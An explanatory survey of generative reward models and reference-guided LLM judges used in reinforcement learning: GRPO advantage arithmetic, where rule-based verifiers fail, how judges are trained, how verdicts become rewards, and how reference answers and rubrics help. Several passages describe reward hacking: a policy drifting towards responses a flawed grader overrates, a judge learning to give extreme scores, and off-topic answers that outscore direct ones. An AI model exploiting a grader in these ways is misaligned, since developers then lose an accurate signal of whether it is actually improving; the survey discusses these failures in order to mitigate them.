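# Generative reward models and reference-guided judges for free-form answers

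## Why programs cannot check many correct answers

A generative reward model is a language model that grades another language model's answers by producing text. Developers use them in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. For some tasks, an ordinary program can compute the score by comparing the last number in a solution with the known result or by running code against tests. But many correct answers can be worded in ways that nobody can list in advance, and a program with fixed rules often scores them incorrectly.

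Researchers have therefore used language models instead of programs to grade answers. The grader may reason in writing before it scores, compare the response with a reference answer that the developers consider correct or good, or write a critique of the response and then give a verdict. These methods are more flexible than a program's strict, predictable check, but they are sometimes wrong. It is still unclear whether a model trained against such a grader gets better at the task or only at getting high scores from it.

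### How a model learns from a reward

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt x, it writes a response y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each response produced during training is called a rollout. Rewards can arrive after every token or every step of reasoning, but most work on free-form answers uses what *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls outcome-level rewards, where every token before the last earns zero and the finished response earns one number. Training changes the policy to raise the expected value of that number. In the simplest method, each rollout shifts the policy's parameters in the direction that would make that rollout more likely, by an amount proportional to its reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model as it stood before this stage of training.

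Raw rewards make a poor guide, because a reward of 1 means little on a question that the policy always gets right. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, deals with this by comparing each rollout with others for the same prompt. The policy answers the prompt G times, the grader returns rewards r_1 to r_G, and rollout i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

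The advantage replaces the reward in the update, and every token of the rollout gets the same advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on how a response's value compares with that of the other responses to the same prompt.

If two of eight rollouts are correct (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage of a correct rollout is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts. The update therefore reinforces each correct rollout more strongly when correct rollouts are rarer. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets √7, or about 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38.

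If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, whether they are all correct or all wrong, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. Because the advantages in a group always sum to zero, GRPO can learn only from differences within the group. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that prompts that are too easy or too hard for the policy contribute nothing. The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 8 when four rollouts are correct, 5.3 when one is, and 0 when none or all are. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system that discards every prompt with a uniform result and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Without that step, more rollouts are wasted as training goes on, because more and more prompts become uniformly correct.

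These calculations use the rewards the grader assigns, whether or not they match the true quality of the answers. If the grader rejects every response to a prompt, that prompt does not change the policy, even if half the responses were right.

### Rewards from preferences and rewards from rules

The older source of rewards is human preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a scalar reward model on these choices, a model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r(x, y), with no text. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, give the usual training objective, the Bradley–Terry loss, which for a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r is

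loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the first response is the preferred one. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over many pairs, which pushes the scores of preferred responses above those of rejected ones. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself and does not show that a response is correct.

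A scalar reward model is attractive because it can score any response, but it learns from a finite set of comparisons. Pan and colleagues point out that training moves the policy towards responses less and less like those the reward model saw, so the reward model has to extrapolate. It will score some of these responses too highly, and the policy will drift towards them because they earn more reward. This is called reward hacking, where the policy gains reward through flaws in the grader instead of through better answers. Scalar models also lack intermediate reasoning, which Aggarwal and colleagues believe makes them mostly ineffective at improving a policy on hard reasoning problems.

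Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a check. Given a prompt, a response and a reference answer, a verification function returns a fixed reward if the response is correct and zero otherwise (some verifiers return values in between). The function is usually a rule-based verifier, a program that extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the reference answer by fixed rules. *Tulu 3* (2024), an early recipe, uses simple rules. For a set of grade-school word problems, the program compares the last number in the response with the label. For instructions with an exact constraint, it checks whether the response obeys the constraint. A program can check code without a reference answer by running it on test inputs, so two solutions that share no lines can both pass.

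Rules of this kind give the policy much less to exploit than a learned score does. But somebody must know the answer beforehand, and the rules must be able to recognise it. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) states that rule-based verification works best where an answer has an unambiguous representation and deterministic equivalence rules are easy to construct.

### Where the rules fail

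Many short answers are also hard for a program to check. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a program would treat as different if it compared only the numbers. A programmer can add a table of unit conversions, but will then need others for currencies, dates and chemical quantities. Another of the paper's examples, from a geometry problem, is harder to fix because a rule that looks only at the two answers cannot determine whether they match. In that problem, 0.5π and 90° are the same angle in radians and degrees. As bare numbers they are about 1.57 and 90, so a rule that always treated them as equal would accept wrong answers to questions that don't involve angles.

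Rule-based checkers fail on longer mathematical expressions for more trivial reasons. Aggarwal and colleagues tested math-verify, a widely used open-source checker that relies on the symbolic algebra library SymPy. It failed to match −4ni with −4in, which differ only in the order of the symbols and in whether the imaginary unit is set in upright type. It also rejected an infinite product that was equivalent to the reference answer. The reference used n as the running index where the response used m, wrote the limits of the product differently, and opened with the words "The generating function is".

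Rule-based checking fails when answers are written in prose. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried two rules on exam questions, one of which quotes the philosopher Laozi and asks what view the passage expresses. The reference answer is that it "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". The first rule accepts a response only if it contains the reference answer, so it would reject a correct paraphrase such as "thinks people can gain knowledge without experience". The second rule scores word overlap, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The paraphrase shares no words with the reference and scores 0. The opposite claim, "affirms the decisive role of practice in understanding", shares seven of nine words and scores 0.78, so this rule can rank a wrong answer far above a right one.

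Answers of several sentences are even harder for a program to check, because they mix the result with reasons or cover several sub-questions in no fixed order. Such answers are common in ordinary teaching material. In the test set of school mathematics questions that Su and colleagues collected, reference answers averaged 33.7 words at elementary level and 53.9 at high-school level. They average 1 word in GSM8K and 1.3 words in MATH, two standard datasets used in much RLVR work.

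A verifier's recall is the share of correct responses it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. For example, a verifier that accepts 86 of 100 correct responses and 2 of 100 wrong ones has a recall of 86% and a false positive rate of 2%. Rule-based verifiers tend to be too strict, accepting few wrong responses but rejecting some correct ones. Huang and colleagues measured an average recall of 86% for such verifiers on mathematical datasets with mostly short answers.

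Under GRPO, wrongly rejecting a correct answer can make the policy less likely to produce it. In the earlier example, two of the eight rollouts are correct. If the verifier accepts "3 hours" but rejects "180 minutes", the accepted rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers. If the verifier rejects both, all eight advantages are zero and the prompt contributes no training signal.

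### How many questions rules can handle

Su and colleagues measured how many questions in their two exam datasets have a single-term numerical answer that rules can check. The share was only 60.3% in the mathematics set, which holds 773,000 question-and-answer pairs from Chinese schools. It was 45.4% in the multi-subject set, which holds 638,000 college-level questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics.

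These figures probably err in both directions. Single numbers are the easiest answers for a rule to check, but a checker such as math-verify also handles some fractions and formulas, so programs can check some of the remaining 39.7% and 54.6%. On the other hand, examiners like questions that they can mark quickly. The multi-subject set also began as multiple-choice questions, a format that favours brief answers, and the researchers then removed the wrong options. Requests to a chatbot for advice or an explanation surely include far fewer single numbers.

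One response is to train only on what rules can check. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) describes a classifier that separates questions whose answers a small parser can check from open-ended analysis. The argument is that a precise reward on a narrower set of tasks works better than a noisy one that counts similar style as correctness. The word-overlap example supports this argument.

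Developers can also rewrite a question so that a program can mark the answer, though the drawbacks depend on the new format. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice problems in mathematics and engineering, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1% to 62.9% and that of the open model Qwen3-235B fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. Some drop is natural, since producing an answer is harder than picking one, but in one problem they examined closely, Qwen3-235B had worked backwards from the options. They then trained a small model separately on three synthetic datasets that covered the same subjects in different answer formats. Its average score over a range of benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 31.8 with full mathematical expressions as answers, to 31.2 with numbers, and to only 25.2 with multiple choice.

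So in mathematics and physics, restricting training to numerical answers reduced that model's performance very little. The case for a more flexible grader is stronger in fields where answers can't be expressed as numbers, as in the question about Laozi.

### Three classes of task

Aggarwal and colleagues sort tasks by what it takes to grade them. A task is easy to verify if simple rules can grade the answer, as with an arithmetic problem, a multiple-choice question, or a function with a test suite.

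A task is hard to verify if a correct answer exists but recognising it takes reasoning. Examples include the infinite product with a renamed index and most of the exam questions with answers in prose. Recall and false positive rate still make sense for such tasks because each response is either right or wrong, even though there is no quick way to check which.

Open-ended tasks have no correct answer. One poem, condolence letter or piece of career advice can be better than another, but readers will disagree about which. A developer can still give the grader a good response as a reference for comparison, but a response that differs from it in every sentence may be just as good. Because responses are not simply right or wrong, the two error rates no longer apply, and graders are usually judged by how well they agree with people's preferences.

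The lines between these classes are not sharp. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines data as unverifiable if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check the answer. A mathematical proof written in prose is unverifiable by this definition, but the division above classes it as hard to verify because the proof is either correct or incorrect. Under the paper's definition, data can also change class as checking tools improve. A single prompt can also fall into more than one class. If it asks for an essay with a length limit, a program can count the words but cannot judge the essay's quality.

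Developers nevertheless build their training around roughly this division. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model of that name, describes using rule-based checkers to grade logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers to grade science and mathematics. Tasks with no verifiable answer go to a generative reward model, which reasons about each response alongside a fixed reference, then estimates how likely the response is to win the comparison.

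## Reward models that reason in text before they score

A generative reward model receives a prompt, one or more responses and grading instructions, then generates text like any other language model. A program extracts the reward from this text or from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible verdicts. A scalar reward model can't generate text because its developers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a number.

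### From text to a number

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, worked out the method for problems with a correct answer. In the simplest version, the model reads a problem x, a solution y and the question I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the score is the probability of "Yes":

r = p(Yes | x, y, I)

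This is a non-reasoning judge. The reasoning version first receives an instruction to verify the solution step by step, and writes a rationale v that checks each step. The question comes after the rationale, so the score becomes

r = p(Yes | x, y, v, I)

Two rationales sampled for the same solution can reach different conclusions. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample K of them, 32 by default, and average the K scores.

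In one example, a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% discount for buying both. He saves $34, but the solution missed the word "each", counted the pair as $8 and arrived at $42. A scalar model gave this solution 0.999. The reasoning judge calculated that the pair cost $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015. When a solution to a harder algebra problem contained an error in one step, the scalar model gave it 0.827 and the reasoning judge 0.438, so many of the judge's 32 rationales presumably missed the error.

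The model in *Generative Reward Models* (2024) reads a prompt with two responses and predicts a token that names the better one, with or without reasoning first. The method doesn't require a defined correct answer, so it also works for open-ended tasks.

Many later judges write the score as text. *RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, has the model write its reasoning and then a score between markers, so that a program can find it. Grading is pointwise if the model grades one response at a time, pairwise if it compares two, and listwise if it scores several together. A developer can add a reference answer to any of the three.

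*Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a broad style of reasoning, which goes through many criteria, with a deep style, in which the judge solves the task before grading. Compared with ordinary critiques, the broad style raised accuracy by 1.1 points on preference tasks and lowered it by 2.0 points on questions with a correct answer. The deep style lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on preference tasks and raised it by 0.6 points on questions with a correct answer. A judge that learned to use the broad style for preferences and the deep style for correctness improved on both. The differences are small, but they suggest that a longer critique helps only if it includes the kind of checking the task needs.

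### Three ways to train a judge

Developers can prompt an existing model to grade responses, but to get a more accurate judge they usually train one. The easiest way is to fine-tune it on verdicts. Each example contains a prompt, the responses and a label, and training minimises −log p(correct verdict | input). Existing preference data has such labels, but they contain no reasoning that the model could learn to follow in reaching a verdict.

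A second recipe also trains the model on written reasoning, usually from a stronger model. Keeping every rationale whose verdict matches the label lets through half of all guesses, because there are only two possible verdicts. Zhang and colleagues got better rationales by giving a reference solution to the model that wrote them. They left the reference out when they fine-tuned the judge, so that it learned to find errors without one. *Generative Reward Models* also describes a judge that learns from its own rationales. One version fine-tunes on them, and another uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred texts more likely relative to rejected ones.

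The third recipe is reinforcement learning on judgement tasks with known labels. No program can check which of two condolence letters is better, but it can easily check whether a judge's verdict matches the label. That turns judging into an ordinary RLVR task, with the judge as the policy. Three systems from 2025 made this approach prominent:

- J1 turns many kinds of task into judgement problems with labels and trains on them with GRPO. Whitehouse and colleagues, several of whom built J1, describe a later use of the recipe. They sampled 16 answers per problem from the policy that the judge would later grade, had a larger model label them correct or incorrect, and kept a balanced set of 18,774. The judge earned 1 if its score matched the label and 0 otherwise. According to *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), J1 also used positional consistency, meaning that the verdict should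 stay the same when the two responses swap places.
- DeepSeek-GRM grades pointwise. As Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, summarise it, the model derives its own evaluation rules and writes a detailed critique, and it learns to do so through reinforcement learning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues list 1.2 million examples for fine-tuning its 16-billion-parameter version and 237,000 for reinforcement learning.
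- RM-R1 combines the second and third recipes. It learns from about 9,000 reasoning traces and then from 64,000 labelled examples with a reward for correct verdicts.

These systems differ in their data and base models, so their scores say little about which recipe works best. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, ran a fairer comparison, in which each recipe started from the same model and the same preference data. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences:

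| Training on HelpSteer2 preferences | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 77.4% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on verdicts | 83.5% | 54.6% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and verdicts | 79.8% | 74.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (Think-J) | 85.3% | 84.1% |

Fine-tuning on verdicts helped one model and made the other much worse. Reinforcement learning did better on both models, and again on a second dataset. The comparison slightly favours reinforcement learning, because the researchers tried two versions of it and reported the better one. Training on more reasoning traces didn't help much either. Fine-tuning on 707 carefully chosen examples gave 80.0% and 76.5%, slightly better than the larger sets of traces in the table.

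A judge can also learn to exploit the reward it is trained on. Huang, He and colleagues had the judge rate how strongly it preferred the better response, and rewarded it when the rating matched the labelled strength. They limited the scale to 1 to 3 because the model tended to give extreme scores.

### Changes to the recipe in 2026

Pointwise judges may hold each response to a different standard. To address this, *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its criteria from the prompt alone, then grade every response against the same list. Hu and colleagues first tested this by prompting Qwen3-Max, without any training, on three benchmarks with two, four and six responses per prompt. Shared criteria beat criteria written separately for each response by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points, respectively. They conclude that shared criteria help more as the number of responses grows. However,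 the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and accuracy was already above 90% on the one with two responses.

One method trains a pointwise judge, which needs a reward for individual scores, using data that only records which of two responses people preferred. For each prompt, the model writes four lists of criteria and uses each list to grade the preferred response twice and the rejected one twice. The reward for a list is the share of the four possible comparisons in which the preferred response scores higher. If the preferred response gets 8 and 6 and the rejected one gets 7 and 5, the list gets a reward of 0.75, because the preferred response scores lower only when 6 is compared with 7. The evaluation that gave 8 gets a reward of 1, because 8 is higher than both 7 and 5, and the one that gave 6 gets 0.5, because 6 is higher than only 5.

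They trained a judge with 4 billion parameters, using only about 5,700 preference pairs for this stage, and then used it to train the policy Qwen3-8B. The policy's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests graded by a language model, rose from 66.5 to 77.6. Training with a judge that wrote separate criteria for each response raised it to 72.1. This is better evidence for shared criteria than the benchmark results because it measures how well a policy performs after training with the judge.

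Rewarding only the verdict also gives every token of a critique the same advantage, as Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-OPD*. A careful critique and a careless one therefore earn the same reward if they reach the same verdict. They also found that training a judge on mixed subjects can make it worse at some of them. When they added safety data to mathematics and code, the judge's accuracy in mathematics fell by 2.96 points.

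Their method starts by training separate specialist judges for mathematics, code and safety. A single student judge then writes critiques, and the specialist for the subject computes the probability that it would have given to each token the student wrote. With q for the specialist's probability and p for the student's, each token gets the signal

a = log q − log p

which they clip to a fixed range. A token with q = 0.6 and p = 0.3 gets +0.69 and becomes more likely. One with q = 0.1 and p = 0.4 gets −1.39 and becomes less likely. With this method, adding safety data cost only 0.97 points in mathematics, and the student slightly beat the specialists on average, with 79.5% against 79.1%. Still, the specialists themselves learned from rewards for verdicts. The student gets much more detailed feedback, but nobody has checked that the reasoning it learns to imitate is sound.

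Liang and colleagues train their judge without human labels. The judge compares two responses eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 if it favours the first response and +1 if it favours the second. The average verdict is added to the average of the labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the training label. Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first response, for an average of −0.25, and the earlier labels average +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the second response counts as better and the five majority verdicts are penalised. If the sum is zero, the example earns no reward. Verdicts that match the label earn a further 0.1 if their critiques are among the most similar to the others.

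Surprisingly, training Qwen3-8B only on its own judgments raised its average over five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning with labels reached 72.5%. This probably worked because many of the judge's errors were random, and agreement over repeated attempts filters those out, although an error the judge makes every time would become a training label.

The last weakness is that the written score can take only a few values. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) passes the reasoning to a scalar reward model. A generator writes criteria, evaluations and a score from 0 to 10 for each response. The scalar model reads this text and outputs its own number just before each written score. It learns to reproduce the labelled ranking y, and the generator's reward for a reasoning trace z is log p(y | x, z),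 the log-probability that the scalar model gives to that ranking. The generator is therefore rewarded for reasoning that helps the scalar model predict the ranking, even when its own written scores are wrong.

The combined model scored 82.8% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether style misleads a judge. A scalar model alone scored 75.7% and a generative one 81.3%. Huang, He and colleagues found no gain from two earlier designs that gave critiques to a scalar model. With the Qwen model and the data in the table above, these scored 77.3% and 75.6% on RewardBench, while a scalar model with no critiques scored 77.3%. Lee and colleagues think such designs do poorly because they learn from fixed critiques, which differ more and more from the ones the model writes as training proceeds. In policy training, the combined model had almost no advantage over a generative judge. The policy trained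 with it won 51.5% of comparisons with the policy trained by the generative judge, which could easily be chance because each experiment was run only once.

### Turning judgements into rewards

GRPO needs one number for each rollout. The simplest choice is the score a pointwise judge writes, but such scores often tie. If a judge gives four rollouts 7, 7, 7 and 5, the mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so the advantages are +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. The policy learns to avoid the last response but not which of the other three is best. Scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

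Hu and colleagues tried a finer scoring scale, but steps of 0.1 often produced scores with little basis in the evaluation, so they settled on half points. Averaging repeated scores worked better. With four evaluations per response instead of one, their judge's average over five benchmarks rose from 77.4% to 80.2%, using four times as much compute.

Soft rewards are a cheaper way to break ties, because they use the judge's uncertainty as well as its verdict. For a yes-or-no judge, the soft reward is the probability of "Yes" given above. For a judge with a numerical scale, it is the expected score

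r = Σ x · p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible scores x, and p(x) is the probability the judge gives to each. Suppose that for one response the probabilities of 6, 7 and 8 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and for another they are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The judge's most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.2 and 6.8. If the four rollouts above had expected scores of 7.2, 7.0, 6.8 and 5.1, their advantages would be +0.81, +0.57, +0.33 and −1.71, and the policy would learn to prefer the first. This takes no extra calls to the judge, though it does require access to the token probabilities.

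A pairwise judge needs something to compare each rollout with. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe a common method that uses the response the policy produces when it always picks the most likely token. The reward for rollout o is the probability that the judge prefers it to this response:

r(o) = p(o preferred | x, o, o_ref)

Alternatively, the judge can compare the rollouts with each other. The reward for rollout i is then its win rate within the group of m:

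r_i = (number of other rollouts that i beats) / (m − 1)

If the judge ranks four rollouts consistently, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. There are no ties, but any consistent ranking of four rollouts gives these numbers, even if the rollouts are almost equally good.

Comparing every pair gets expensive quickly. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore also use a pivot, one rollout picked at random and paired with each of the others. They run every comparison in both orders, because judges tend to favour a response for its position. The judge scores both responses in a pair, so the reward for a rollout other than the pivot is

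r_i = ½ [score of i when shown first + score of i when shown second]

and the pivot's reward is its average over all the comparisons. A pivot works less well if the judge gives only a winner. When the pivot happens to be poor, most rollouts beat it and tie.

Wang and colleagues replace the pivot with several anchors, responses that the starting model wrote before training began. Each rollout's reward is proportional to the number of anchors it beats. A listwise judge can instead score the whole group in one call, as long as all the responses fit into its prompt. The number of calls per prompt is as follows:

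| Method | Calls for m rollouts | m = 8 | m = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group in one list | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One score or verdict probability per rollout | m | 8 | 16 |
| One pivot, both orders | 2(m − 1) | 14 | 30 |
| Average of four scores per rollout | 4m | 32 | 64 |
| All pairs, one order | m(m − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| All pairs, both orders | m(m − 1) | 56 | 240 |
| Eight anchors, one order | 8m | 64 | 128 |

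The difference in the number of calls matters more for a reasoning judge, because it writes a critique at every call. The judgements in one of Su, Pan and colleagues' experiments averaged 4,395 tokens. At that length, comparing every pair of eight rollouts in both orders would take about 246,000 tokens per prompt, while comparing seven of them with the eighth as a pivot, also in both orders, would take about 62,000.

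Comparing m rollouts with anchors takes fewer calls than comparing all pairs only if there are fewer than (m − 1)/2 anchors, though Wang and colleagues present anchors as the more efficient method. In their main experiments, with eight rollouts and eight anchors, anchors needed 64 calls and all pairs needed 28. Training with anchors still took less time, 10.6 hours compared with 13.2, so the number of calls evidently doesn't determine the total time.

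*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* describes training a policy with DPO directly on the judge's pairwise preferences, without converting them to numerical scores.

### Why probabilities collapse after written reasoning

Soft rewards work best when the judge gives its verdict immediately. After a written critique, the verdict is usually a foregone conclusion. If the critique ends by explaining that response A is better, the probability of "A" as the next token is close to 1, however doubtful the comparison was. The uncertainty has moved to an earlier point, where the judge could have written a different critique. In symbols, the probability that the judge prefers A is

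p(A | x) = Σ p(v | x) · p(A | x, v)

where the sum runs over all the critiques v it might write, and x stands for everything it reads. If 70% of those critiques favour A, the true figure is about 0.7. A single critique shows only the last factor, which will be close to 0 or 1.

Wang and colleagues found that when a pointwise judge reasoned before its verdict, the probability of a positive verdict was at most 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and at least 0.9 in 46.0%. Small differences between such scores can still do harm under GRPO. If four good rollouts get 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, as large as if the rollouts really differed in quality.

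Their alternative, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), ignores the probabilities and counts each rollout's wins against either the other rollouts or anchors. A reasoning judge's verdict can change from one critique to the next, so RRC can repeat each comparison eight times and take the majority verdict. If comparisons within the group form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, RRC accepts the verdicts with the clearest majorities first and drops any that would contradict them.

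They tested the method by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before it answers. The measure was AlpacaEval 2, on which a language model compares the policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model. All the judges learned from the same preference data:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% |
| Verdict probability | 35.8% |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% |
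| Wins against anchors | 39.4% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3% |

Counting wins against anchors accounts for 3.6 points of the 5.5-point difference between 35.8% and 41.3%, and voting accounts for the rest. The gain was smaller for a policy that answered without reasoning, from 32.3% to 34.8%. AlpacaEval 2 also resembles the reward, since both count wins in comparisons made by a language model. But the policy's accuracy on mathematics problems, which doesn't depend on a language model's preferences, also rose from 41.2% to 48.6%.

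It is less clear that collapsed probabilities caused the lower score. If they did, a judge that gives its verdict without reasoning should have done better, but the policy it trained reached only 35.1%. Averaging the probabilities over many critiques should also have helped, because it recovers the values in between. Wang and colleagues tried this with a smaller judge and as many calls as RRC uses. The win rate was 30.1%, compared with 36.4% for RRC when it counted wins within the group and 35.8% when it counted wins against anchors. The number of opponents may matter more, since the probability method compares each rollout with a single response, whereas RRC compares it with seven other rollouts or eight anchors.

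Wang and colleagues also argue that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another, which is doubtful for wins within the group. Once RRC has removed the cycles, eight rollouts always have 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins. Even if all eight are equally good and their order is random, the policy still receives full-size advantages. Anchors avoid this problem, because equally good rollouts should beat about the same number of them. But once the policy improves enough to beat every anchor, every rollout gets the same reward and the policy stops learning. A developer could replace the anchors with newer responses, but Wang and colleagues chose fixed ones to keep the standard from shifting during training.

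## Judges that compare a response with a reference answer

One problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* is to count the positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 that end in the digit 3. A judge given only the response "13" has to count them itself to tell that the response is wrong, but a judge also given the reference answer, 14, only has to compare the two numbers. Su and colleagues therefore consider comparing easier than grading without a reference, which they say is as hard as finding the first mistake in a response.

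*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges with and without the reference answer in their prompts. Without it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. Every other judge also did worse except the smallest, whose accuracy was about 44% either way, below the 50% expected from guessing.

A judge with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem, but it may still have to do some algebra to tell whether the response matches. Yan and colleagues found that judges often reject an unsimplified expression because it looks unlike the reference, without checking whether the two are equal.

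Without a reference, a judge can mistake a plausible response for a correct one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), making such a judge commit to its own answer first lowered its false positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. In effect, the judge writes its own reference, so this should help only with problems the judge can solve.

### One judgement, step by step

A reference-guided judge takes three inputs instead of two:

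reward = R(question, reference, response)

Suppose the question is "Is quantum physics deterministic?" and the reference answer is "No". The policy reasons for several paragraphs and ends with "No, quantum physics is not deterministic; it is probabilistic." In Su and colleagues' design, a program puts the last non-empty line of the response into the judge's prompt, along with the question, the reference, and an instruction to output 1 if the line matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Here the judge should output 1, which becomes the reward. The soft reward would instead be the probability the judge assigns to the token "1".

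References also make it easy to label data for training a judge. While training a policy, Su and colleagues had it answer 40,000 questions four times each, and a 72-billion-parameter model compared every answer with the reference. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on the resulting 160,000 verdicts. Because the answers came from a policy in training, they varied in quality and format, as they would when the judge was in use.

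### Other uses of a reference

In the quantum physics example, the reference is the correct answer and the response has to match it. Open-ended tasks have no such answer, but a reference can still show what a good response looks like. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a judge an instruction, two responses and a reference, and ask which response follows the instruction better. In their prompt, RefEval, they describe the reference as a successful response and direct the judge to check facts against it, consider how closely each response matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. This last direction guards against padding, but it could also penalise a response for making a good point that isn't in the reference.

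A reference can also be a baseline to beat, in which case it doesn't have to be especially good. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, train a policy to write long factual answers. An automatic checker splits each answer into claims and looks for evidence on the web. If it finds T claims and can support F of them, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if the response beats the reference, otherwise 0]

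The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail, and the developer chooses their weights, λ and μ. A language model decides whether the response or the reference is better, where the reference is the starting model's own answer to the same question. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

The comparison with the reference is meant to keep the policy on the subject. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. If such a response contained 40 claims, all correct, the first term of its reward would be 0.98 and the logarithm 3.71. A direct answer with nine correct claims out of ten would get only 0.82 and 2.30. The irrelevant response scores higher on both terms, so only the comparison can penalize it. Beating the reference shows that a response is better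 than what the model wrote before training, but doesn't show that it is correct.

Finally, a reference can be the basis for a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. Suppose a parent asks how to care for a child with a mild fever. A model might derive four criteria from a doctor's answer: the response recommends fluids (1 point), gives the dose of paracetamol by weight (2), warns against aspirin (3) and explains when to see a doctor (2). A response that leaves out only the dose earns 6 of 8 points, or 0.75. The judge compares the response with the criteria instead of the doctor's wording, so a response that shares no sentence with the reference can still get full marks.

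Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers*. In one experiment they cite, a policy trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for one trained with rubrics written with them. They also point out that a better judge can't repair a rubric whose criteria are wrong. Missing criteria seem to do less damage. In another experiment they cite, incomplete rubrics lowered scores gradually, while rubrics with reversed criteria cut them from 23.4 to 2.9.

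### What the judge sees

Showing the judge only the final line keeps the prompt short and hides persuasive but mistaken reasoning. It also lets a correct answer reached through flawed steps pass, which Gupta and Joshi count as a false positive if the developer wants to reward valid reasoning and not only correct answers. The program that extracts the answer can fail too. Gupta and Joshi report that changing the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points. In Su and colleagues' design, the judge would presumably reject a correct answer followed by a closing remark on a new line, because it would see only the remark.

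The question helps a judge compare a response with the reference answer. Without it, a judge could hardly tell that "Quantum physics is not deterministic" means the same as "No". Yan and colleagues found that judges often reject a list of correct values because its order differs from the reference. The order matters if the question asks for the coordinates of a point, but not if it asks for the two solutions of an equation.

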